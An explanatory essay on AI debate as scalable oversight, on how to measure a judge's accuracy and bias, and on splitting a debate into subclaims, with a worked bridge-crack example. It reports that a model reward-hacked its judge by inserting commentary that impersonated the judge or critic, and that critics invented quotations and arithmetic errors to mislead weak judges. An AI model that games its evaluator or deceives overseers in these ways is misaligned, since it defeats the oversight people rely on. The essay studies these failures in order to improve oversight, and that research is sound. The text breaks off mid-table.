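# Judging AI Debates Claim by Claim: Measuring a Judge's Accuracy and Cognitive Bias

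## AI debate and the problem of the fallible judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know much less about the subject than they do, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided.

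Researchers who test AI debate mostly score the judge on the final decision, so a judge who picks the correct answer in eight debates out of ten is 80% accurate. But a judge who reaches the right decision may still have believed some false statements in the debate. The alternative is to split the debate into single statements, establish which are true, and have the judge rule on each. Very few researchers have tried this, so much of the case for it rests on argument and on experiments designed for other purposes.

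### Work that people cannot check

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn them by imitation. For other tasks, the person can't give a demonstration but can recognise success. For example, someone who couldn't work the joints of an unfamiliar robot through a backflip could still see whether it landed one. For a third group of tasks, the person can't judge even the finished work, because the answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong and the person may be unable to tell, so the criticism needs to be criticised in turn. In a debate, two systems attack each other's arguments until they reach a point simple enough for the person to decide.

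The general problem is called scalable oversight, and it already arises in practice. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces a model that sounds truthful whether or not it is. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*. These include the limits of what non-experts can verify and biased judgment, both of which debate has to cope with.

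### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript of the question, answers and statements, then gives a verdict on who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, neither gains by going easy on the other. A single model can play both sides over many debates, much as Go programs have learned by playing themselves, and training strengthens whatever wins verdicts. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

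Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge favours Bali until the Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, then favours it again when the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, flights and the weather in every month, but the judge hears almost none of this. The hope is that strong debaters will choose the line of argument that matters most, so that the judge can decide well without hearing the others.

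Computer science offers some reason to think that debate could help a weak judge settle harder questions than it could alone. Suppose *H* is a judge who can only carry out quick checks, and *q* is the question. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*). With one adviser, who searches for a supporting statement *x*, the judge can say yes whenever some *x* passes the check: ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent then chooses a reply *y*, the first debater wins only with an *x* that survives every possible reply: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Further rounds continue the alternation between ∃ and ∀. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, and a number of rounds that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, the game settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

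Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a large question with little checking. Suppose one debater gives the wrong number of primes below a million. She must also give the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one of them is also wrong, and her opponent says which. She must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, a single number remains. The judge only has to add the counts at each step and check whether that last number is prime.

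Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies. The original version of debate also assumed an honest debater with an enormous computing budget. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later reduced this requirement to a polynomial number of steps. Debate also depends on the judge getting that last small check right, which is a safe assumption with primes but much less safe when people rule on arguments in ordinary language.

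### The premise, and what it asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They reason that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, whereas the opponent only needs to find one inconsistency. They tried this informally with a photograph that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest debater points to its green eye. The liar, who has claimed it shows a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below the patch, and there isn't. The liar has to keep telling new lies to defend the earlier ones, until the two sides disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal to the judge.

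For the same reason, the rules allow a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this unnatural. A judge who hears a moving argument and a misleading one from the same debater may still believe the moving one after the misleading one has been exposed.

The premise is an empirical claim, as much about judges as about debaters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, raises two doubts about it. The premise may fail outside subjects where facts are easy to check, and people may judge badly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues had a related worry about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the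 opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggest that debate may amplify either a judge's good reasoning or their bias. A biased judge who adjusts when someone exposes the bias could reach better answers than they would alone. But if the judge accepts whatever confirms the bias, the debaters have a reason to supply more of it, and the judge ends up worse off than before. Irving and Askell therefore propose a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though they call this an intuition and say nobody knows which side of it people fall on.

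To find out, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues, who used both people and a language model as advisers, assigned the adviser the correct answer with a probability of one half, so that the judge could not simply trust the adviser. Experimenters also need ground truth labels, fixed independently of the judge, to score the judge's decisions. But debate is meant to settle questions for which there is no other source of truth, so Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

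The judge in a debate can be a model. Because human time is expensive, the original proposal replaced the human judge in most debates with a model trained to predict the human's decisions. Later experiments have used both human judges and language models. When the judge is a model, the usual arrangement is the one that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes for scalable oversight in general, in which a less capable evaluator oversees a more capable system. A model judge is cheap and does not tire, but if it has learned from human decisions, it may also have learned the mistakes that people make consistently.

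### Random and systematic error

All judges make mistakes. For training, the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number.

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict in 20% of debates, and these errors are random, meaning they are unrelated to the kind of question and independent of other judges' errors. If nine such judges vote, the majority is wrong in only about 2% of debates. Training on many verdicts averages out errors in a similar way. An honest debater still wins 80% of the time, so training still rewards honesty, and the errors mostly slow learning.

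Now suppose instead that all the judges are right about the same four questions in five and wrong about the fifth, because it is of a kind that misleads them all. Their accuracy is again 80%, but on the misleading questions all nine judges vote for the wrong answer, so the majority is wrong in 20% of debates, as often as a single judge. A debater in training will learn to lie on these questions because lying always wins, and training on more verdicts will reinforce the lying.

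Errors that judges share in this way are systematic, and they are the main concern of *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The agenda lists sources of error in human raters, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. It assumes that each model output has a quality that somebody could in principle know, even if the rater cannot see it at the time. Without such an assumption, it would make little sense to call a rater's preference an error. The agenda proposes studying remedies such as giving more weight to confident raters and pooling several people's ratings. However, pooling can only remove errors that the raters do not share, and Irving and Askell note that a majority vote can also make slightly bad judgment worse.

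Psychologists know a good deal about these distortions. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring, where an irrelevant starting figure pulls a numerical estimate towards it, and context effects, where an irrelevant third option changes a preference between two others. They argue that the same distortions bias the feedback developers use to train AI systems, although few people have applied the psychological literature to judgments about free-form text.

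A judge's error rate also depends on which points it has to decide. A judge may go wrong on only a small share of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters have some control over which points it decides. The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes how their play could concentrate on the points the judge gets wrong. Similarly, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect that when AI systems do research for human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about research in general and doesn't rest on measurements of debate, but the same mechanism applies. It suggests that a judge's average accuracy is little evidence of safety unless one also knows where the errors lie.

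### The cracked bridge

Suppose inspectors find a crack in a steel girder of a road bridge. One debater argues that a faulty weld caused it, and the other argues that overloading did. Engineers later cut out the damaged section, examine it and conclude that the weld was at fault. Their conclusion provides the ground truth for the verdict.

A debater's root claim is the answer that debater defends, here "a faulty weld caused the crack" or "overloading caused the crack". A subclaim is a single statement within the debate that a judge can rule true or false separately from the verdict. Each debater offers three subclaims, and the bridge's records or the engineering literature show whether each one is true.

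| Debater | Subclaim | Ground truth | Judge's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld | The crack starts at a welded joint. | True | Accepts |
| Weld | A scan from before the crack appeared shows a hollow inside that weld. | True | Accepts |
| Weld | The welder who made the joint held no certificate. | False | Accepts |
| Overloading | Lorries above the posted weight limit crossed the bridge in the weeks before the inspection. | True | Accepts |
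| Overloading | Gauges on the girder recorded strain above its design limit. | False | Accepts |
| Overloading | A weld that survives its first year cannot fail later. | False | Rejects |

An argument contains subclaims and also inference steps, which link a set of subclaims or quotations to the claim they are meant to support. Suppose a debater argues that a weld caused a crack because the crack starts at the weld and the weld had a hollow in it. Even if both subclaims are true, the step could fail because the hollow was too small to matter. A judge can also assess a step without being able to assess its parts. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows nothing about an advanced branch of mathematics but can see that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept.

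The judge concludes that the weld was at fault. The strain readings made the judge hesitate, but the judge reasoned that a sound weld would have withstood the extra load. The verdict is correct, but the judge has accepted two false subclaims out of six.

Anyone who scores only the verdict will give this judge full marks. In training, the weld debater gets the whole reward for a transcript that includes a made-up story about a certificate, and the verdict does not distinguish that story from the scan, which was real evidence. If judges in general are easily swayed by talk of credentials, debaters will learn to supply it. The false strain readings did not change the verdict this time, but they could have decided a debate about another bridge with no scan to contradict them. If the overloading debater had looked up the welder's certificate, a judge who strictly applied the rule about exposed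 flaws would have ruled against the correct answer.

In the judge's defense, debate is meant to spare the judge from having to understand everything. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes, and they warn that judging a statement from the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting a hard task into parts useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they regard how far this holds for the kind of research they have in mind as an open question. It is similarly unclear whether to call this judge accurate, since the judge was right about the bridge but made two mistakes about the evidence, which concerned a certificate and some gauge readings. Those mistakes may be what one should expect from a layperson who got the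 important thing right, or they may be the first sign of a weakness that better debaters will find.

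## What scoring the whole debate can and cannot show

Most of the evidence about AI debate comes from scoring whole debates, which works well for some questions. It can show whether people judge better after a debate than before it, or whether a judge gets worse as the debaters learn to exploit it, but not which statements the judge believed while reaching the verdict.

### How researchers score verdicts

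The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. Most debates offer two answers, so a judge who guesses at random will be about 50% accurate.

Accuracy after a debate doesn't show what the debate contributed, because the judge may have known the answer already. So some researchers also ask for the judge's answer before the debate and measure the change in accuracy. This change equals the share of judges who switched from the wrong answer to the right one, minus the share who switched from right to wrong. A gain of 16 percentage points could mean that 16% of judges switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, or that 40% switched to the right answer and the debate misled 24% into switching to the wrong one.

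Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, the verdict is correct about 80% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the judge's confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A judge who reports 50% confidence every time scores 0.25, and a judge who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

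Accuracy can flatter a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge has to say whether each of 100 solutions to a maths problem is correct, and 80 of them are. A judge who accepts 78 of the correct solutions and 18 of the 20 wrong ones is 80% accurate, despite catching almost no errors. Another judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and only 8 of the wrong ones, and is also 80% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates these two judges. It uses the number of correct solutions the judge accepts (*TP*) and rejects (*FN*), and the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects (*TN*) and accepts (*FP*):

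MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The MCC is 1 when every ruling is right, around 0 when the rulings are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every ruling is wrong. In the example, the judge who accepts nearly everything gets 0.15 and the more discerning judge gets 0.42.

### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their experiments around comparing judgments before and after debate. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about and wrote ten subtopics for each, with one true and one false statement per subtopic. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement about American policy was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid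 for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

Across five experiments, 507 people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading each debate.

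The main result comes from far fewer than 507 people. Among the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy did not change reliably (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group's low starting accuracy is probably not the only reason it improved. If all 92 judges had answered by coin toss the second time, they would have gained about nine points, but their switches don't look random. Working back from the percentages, 19 of the 54 judges who started wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started right switched away from it. After consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser, they were about as likely to switch away from the right answer (18 of 41) as to it (16 of 39). Yet average confidence rose more after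 consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges learned anything beyond the statement under debate. The debaters had to argue in line with a general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, so a judge who accepted that belief should do better on other subtopics too. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the subtopic they had answered before the debate, but the researchers couldn't distinguish 58.4% from chance.

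Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied subjects on which people have stronger opinions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. In the latest version of their paper, debate beats consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 claims, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges could question the advisers, which were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

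Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 6.9 points among mainstream judges and 7.0 among sceptics. The headline figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. They show an advantage for debate of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while it raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics is also small enough to be chance (*p* = .2).

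Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly informative after a debate and worse than useless after a consultancy. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

### What an average hides

When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, the results were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the change was just short of statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

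These models already knew many of the answers. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers wrote a general belief about the topic into each judge's instructions. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the other half. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 follow.

| Belief in the judge's instructions | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
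| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |
| All judges | 52.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 48% |

Under debate, judges with true beliefs became slightly more accurate, while judges with false beliefs, who were already wrong nearly every time, became even less accurate. The groups were the same size, so the gain and the loss largely cancelled out, and the bottom row shows almost no change. Under consultancy, the changes were larger and in the opposite direction for each group. GPT-5.2 had a similar split under debate. Its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5%, while the accuracy of its false-belief judges dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%.

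These judges may not have been holding on to beliefs in any ordinary sense. Carro and colleagues told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers concede that some of the results may come from how each model handled this conflict. Pooling the judges has the same arithmetic effect either way, and the researchers could undo it only because they had assigned the beliefs and knew how to divide the judges.

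Averages also hide differences between judges. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges of debates between humans were 84% accurate overall, but the top two judges got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half was at least 90% accurate.

The advisers' skill also affects the figure. Judges in that study were 74% accurate with a human consultant and 80% accurate with an AI one. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but Michael and colleagues suggest that judges did better with the AI because it was much worse at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. An accuracy of 80% therefore describes a judge working with particular debaters, and there is no reason to expect the same judge to reach 80% with more skilled ones.

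### Following a judge through training

In the studies so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when debaters do. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's ratings replace human ones. Reward hacking means that the system in training earns higher ratings by exploiting the rater's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

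Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether each final answer was correct. In the baseline, the solver worked alone. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both. The same model trained as both solver and critic. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, so that training would resemble a situation in which nobody knows the answer.

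The solver trained without a critic soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. One way it did this was to add commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and did not decline afterward. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

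This success depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Verdict measures are most useful here. From the reward alone, the baseline seemed to be improving, but the falling MCC showed that the judge was failing. However, calculating the MCC requires the correct answers, which Kenton and colleagues had because they chose maths. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, so nobody could calculate the MCC for them.

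### Right for the wrong reasons, wrong for one

Suppose a second judge hears the debate about the cracked bridge, accepts the three true subclaims, and rejects both the story about the welder's certificate and the false strain readings. But this judge wrongly believes that a weld that survives its first year cannot fail later. The weld on this bridge is ten years old, so the judge rules it out as the cause and blames overloading. When only the final verdict is scored, the second judge gets no marks despite being right about five of the six subclaims, while the first judge gets full marks after being right about four.

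With enough debates, some of this evens out, since a judge who believes many false statements will eventually get verdicts wrong because of them. But a larger sample only makes the accuracy estimate more precise. A judge who is 70% accurate might follow the argument in 40% of debates and guess in the rest, getting half of those right. Another judge with the same accuracy might follow every argument but fall for one kind of trick that comes up in 30% of debates. The second judge is more dangerous to train with, but both would still score about 70% however many verdicts were collected.

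An experimenter can sometimes separate such cases by changing one feature of the debates and checking whether the verdicts change. For example, Carro and colleagues ran each debate in both orders so that a preference for the first or last speaker would not distort the results. This method works only for weaknesses that someone has thought of in advance.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own measure. They scored only the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They also point out that scoring only the final answer makes the judge's job harder. A judge who finds a mistake in the solution may still have to work out the correct answer independently, because the mistake may not have affected the final answer. Part of the appeal of debate was that a judge would only need to check one small step, and a judge who has to rule on the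 final answer can lose that advantage.

The researchers made some of their most worrying observations by reading the transcripts. In one set of runs, they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In another variant, the researchers instructed the critic to mislead this weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed them, and training didn't correct the behaviour. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The judge's MCC was lower, which indicated a problem, but identifying it as invented arithmetic errors required reading what the critic had written.

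In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic had to work out for itself which it was. In a separate test, the same model had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to sway. These problems call for different remedies, but the verdicts could not show which had occurred. If the judge had ruled on each of the critic's points, the researchers could have checked whether it rejected sound objections, or accepted them and kept its verdict anyway.

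### The case for scoring verdicts

A good reply to these objections is that training uses the verdict. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, apart from penalties for length and format. The judge's opinion of any single step affected training only through those votes. Two judges that would give the same verdict on every possible debate would therefore train a model in the same way, even if one of them misjudged many of the individual claims.

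*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, an earlier study of debate, scored consultancy by the judge's answer, not by how well the consultant performed. In an online discussion, a member of the team gave much the same reason for this choice, saying they were interested in the feedback the consultant would receive in training.

Experimenters can also use verdicts to separate more serious errors from less serious ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate helped on code and logic problems mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. That is the most worrying error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning. Verdicts are also convenient, because an experimenter needs only one label per debate and doesn't have to decide which sentences count as separate claims.

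Paying attention to smaller pieces may not help either. Kenton and colleagues had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, which they expected the judge to find easier to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the model spent effort on the format that it needed for the mathematics. This is weak evidence against claim-level judging, because the judge still decided whether the final answer was correct and the reward still came from that decision. But it suggests that breaking an argument into pieces can make the argument worse.

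The reply is convincing for debates like those the judge has already seen. If the verdicts are right, the reward goes to the right side, and any mistakes the judge makes in reaching them do no immediate harm. The reply is less convincing for later debates, because training changes them. Stories like the one about the welder's certificate may become more common and start to decide verdicts. Two judges with identical records so far may then perform very differently. Knowing which claims each judge would accept would help predict which one will fail.

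When nobody knows the answer to the main question, nobody can score the judge's verdict, but it may still be possible to check whether a quotation is genuine or a sum is correct. A judge's mistakes on such points could then warn that its verdicts may be wrong. The reliability of that warning would need testing, because none of these experiments tested whether a judge's mistakes about single claims predict wrong verdicts later on.

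## What counts as a subclaim and how a debate is split

To score a judge on single claims, someone first has to split the transcript into a list of them. The six subclaims in the bridge debate were already written out, but debaters normally write paragraphs that mix facts, guesses and conclusions. AI debate researchers have no agreed procedure for separating these. Most of the useful evidence comes from automated fact-checking, where researchers have been splitting text into small claims for several years.

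Much of that work builds on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had language models write short biographies and measured the share of facts in each one that Wikipedia supported. Its unit was the "atomic fact", a short sentence conveying one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse because those written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of these sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

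### What makes a subclaim usable

A usable subclaim makes one point, makes sense out of context, can be labelled true or false, and bears on the verdict. All four conditions are hard to apply to ordinary prose.

If a judge rejects "the crack starts at a welded joint and the welder held no certificate", nobody can tell which half the judge doubted. The statement needs to be split, but splitting has no natural end. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides easily into one claim about each state but also yields "California exists" if split further. They therefore leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split. In a debate, it is sensible to stop when no reasonable judge would accept one part of the statement and reject another.

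The second condition is difficult to meet because debaters rely on earlier turns. Replacing "it" with "the crack" may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A checker that sees only her name may find evidence about another person with the same name. Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. An automatic checker was right about 68.7% of the claims without added context, and 73.4% to 76.2% after a model added context, depending on the method. But if the added context is "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957", a mistake in the date would make the whole claim false. In a separate experiment, 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims contained unnecessary facts of this kind.

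Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether an extracted claim has enough context by checking it twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored, to see whether the label changes. The label changed for about one claim in eight across four automatic splitting methods and two search engines. Each version had its own web search, so different search results may explain some of the changes.

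Debates are harder to split than biographies because debaters talk about each other's claims. A careless splitter could wrongly record "Even if the gauges were right, a sound weld would have held" as conceding that the gauges were right. Other statements depend on an earlier false claim. For example, "the uncertified welder also rushed the job" is hard to call true or false if the welder did hold a certificate. Min and colleagues met the same problem in biographies, and labelled a fact irrelevant if it depended on an earlier fact that was unsupported.

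Hedges make the third condition hard to apply. "The hollow may have weakened the weld" is compatible with almost any evidence, so a debater who hedges everything will rarely say anything false. But deleting the hedge would be unfair to a debater who was being careful. The splitter can instead record the underlying claim, "the hollow weakened the weld", with the hedge next to it. Similarly, "an engineer reported high strain" may be true even if the strain was normal, so the report and the strain need separate entries.

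Value judgments, such as "the council should have closed the bridge", have no factual label. Recognising them takes practice. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson by whether they contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's splitting method, removes opinions and skips any sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context. This is acceptable for fact-checking, but someone studying a judge should keep the unclear sentences on the list without a label, since one of them may have misled the judge.

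Some true statements mislead. Overweight lorries did cross the bridge in the weeks before the inspection, but if they had crossed every week for ten years, saying so would wrongly suggest that those weeks were unusual. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, trained annotators split more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions about what the politician said and implied. A debate splitter could likewise add "more overweight lorries than usual crossed in those weeks" as a separate subclaim. The debater may deny having meant this, so it's worth asking the judge how they understood the original statement.

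The last condition, that a subclaim should bear on the verdict, is easy to apply too strictly. The welder's certification, or lack of it, is weak evidence of why the girder cracked, but a judge impressed by credentials may rely on it heavily. A splitter who drops that claim as irrelevant removes one that would have exposed the bias. It is better to include whatever a debater offers as a reason, along with anything else the judge relied on. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project on how people judge debates, proposes recording the reasoning behind each judgment as well as the dialogue and evidence, which would help identify the statements the judge relied on.

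### Facts and the steps between them

Suppose the overloading debater argues that overweight lorries crossed the bridge in the weeks before the inspection, that the inspectors then found a crack, and that overloading therefore caused it. The first two claims are true, but the conclusion is false and doesn't follow from them. The crack could have been there before the lorries came, or the girder could have borne the extra load easily. A judge who ruled only on the first two claims could get both right and still believe the false conclusion.

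The inference step therefore needs its own entry on the list. The judge can be asked whether the two statements, if true, give good reason to believe that overloading caused the crack, and the correct answer is no.

Fact-checkers can mostly ignore such steps because they usually split a sentence into parts that together mean the same as the original. The sentence about California and New York is true exactly when both of its parts are. In a debate, however, the subclaims are reasons for a root claim that goes beyond them.

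Even in fact-checking, splitting a claim can destroy an important connection between its parts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists the loss of causal, comparative and contrastive relationships among the errors found. For example, a splitter might reduce "the weld failed because it had a hollow in it" to "the weld failed" and "the weld had a hollow in it". Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* by making the model name the relationships in a sentence before splitting it and instructing it to preserve them.

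Keeping the "because" produces a causal subclaim, "the hollow caused the weld to fail", which an engineer can label true or false. That label doesn't show whether the debater's evidence supports the subclaim. A judge may correctly accept a causal claim but do so because of a bad argument, which means misjudging the inference from the evidence to the claim.

Sometimes a splitter can turn a faulty step into a factual question by writing out the missing premise. The argument about the lorries seems to depend on the premise that they put more load on the girder than a sound weld could bear, which an engineer can check. But somebody has to guess which premise the debater had in mind, and however many premises are added, there is still a step from them to the conclusion.

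Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) handle missing steps differently in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. In their method for comparing language models, a critic can object that an answer is obscure, for example because it asserts a major claim without justification. The critic has to point to the gap, and whoever rules on the objection decides whether the gap is real but doesn't have to fill it.

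### Who does the splitting

The debaters can split the debate themselves. In the method that Marro and colleagues tested on mathematics with eight language models, one model answers a question and another looks for a flaw. The critic must identify a specific error and give evidence that someone can check locally, such as a counterexample. Only that point is judged, so no outsider has to interpret the argument and attention stays on what is in dispute. However, a false statement is never judged if the opponent misses it or also believes it. Debaters may also choose a split that suits them, which is a particular problem for recursive debate.

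An expert can split the transcript afterwards and will probably notice assumptions that both debaters missed, but one who knows the answer may split the argument with hindsight. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the political claims described above. The annotators who split those claims could see the fact-checkers' explanation, so some of their questions came from the evidence instead of the claim. Akhter and colleagues split their own claims without using the evidence.

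A split can favour one side without containing any errors. The judge in the bridge example was right about four of the six subclaims, or 67%. Suppose an expert divides the weld debater's statement about the scan into three subclaims: someone scanned the weld, the scan took place before the crack appeared, and it shows a hollow. The judge correctly accepts all three, so the score rises to six out of eight, or 75%, even though the judge's beliefs haven't changed. On the weld debater's claims alone, it rises from two out of three to four out of five. An expert who knows that the weld was at fault could easily split the weld argument in more detail, so it would be safer to hide the outcome from whoever does the splitting.

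Language models can split text more cheaply than people can, and their splits often resemble human ones. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. Where they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more. In *VetScore* (2026), researchers manually checked a model's splits of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. They found problems in 11, mostly small shifts in meaning or incomplete splits, and correcting these made little difference to the scores.

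The choice of instructions can matter much more. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods on the same chatbot answers, all with GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims produced | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
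| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

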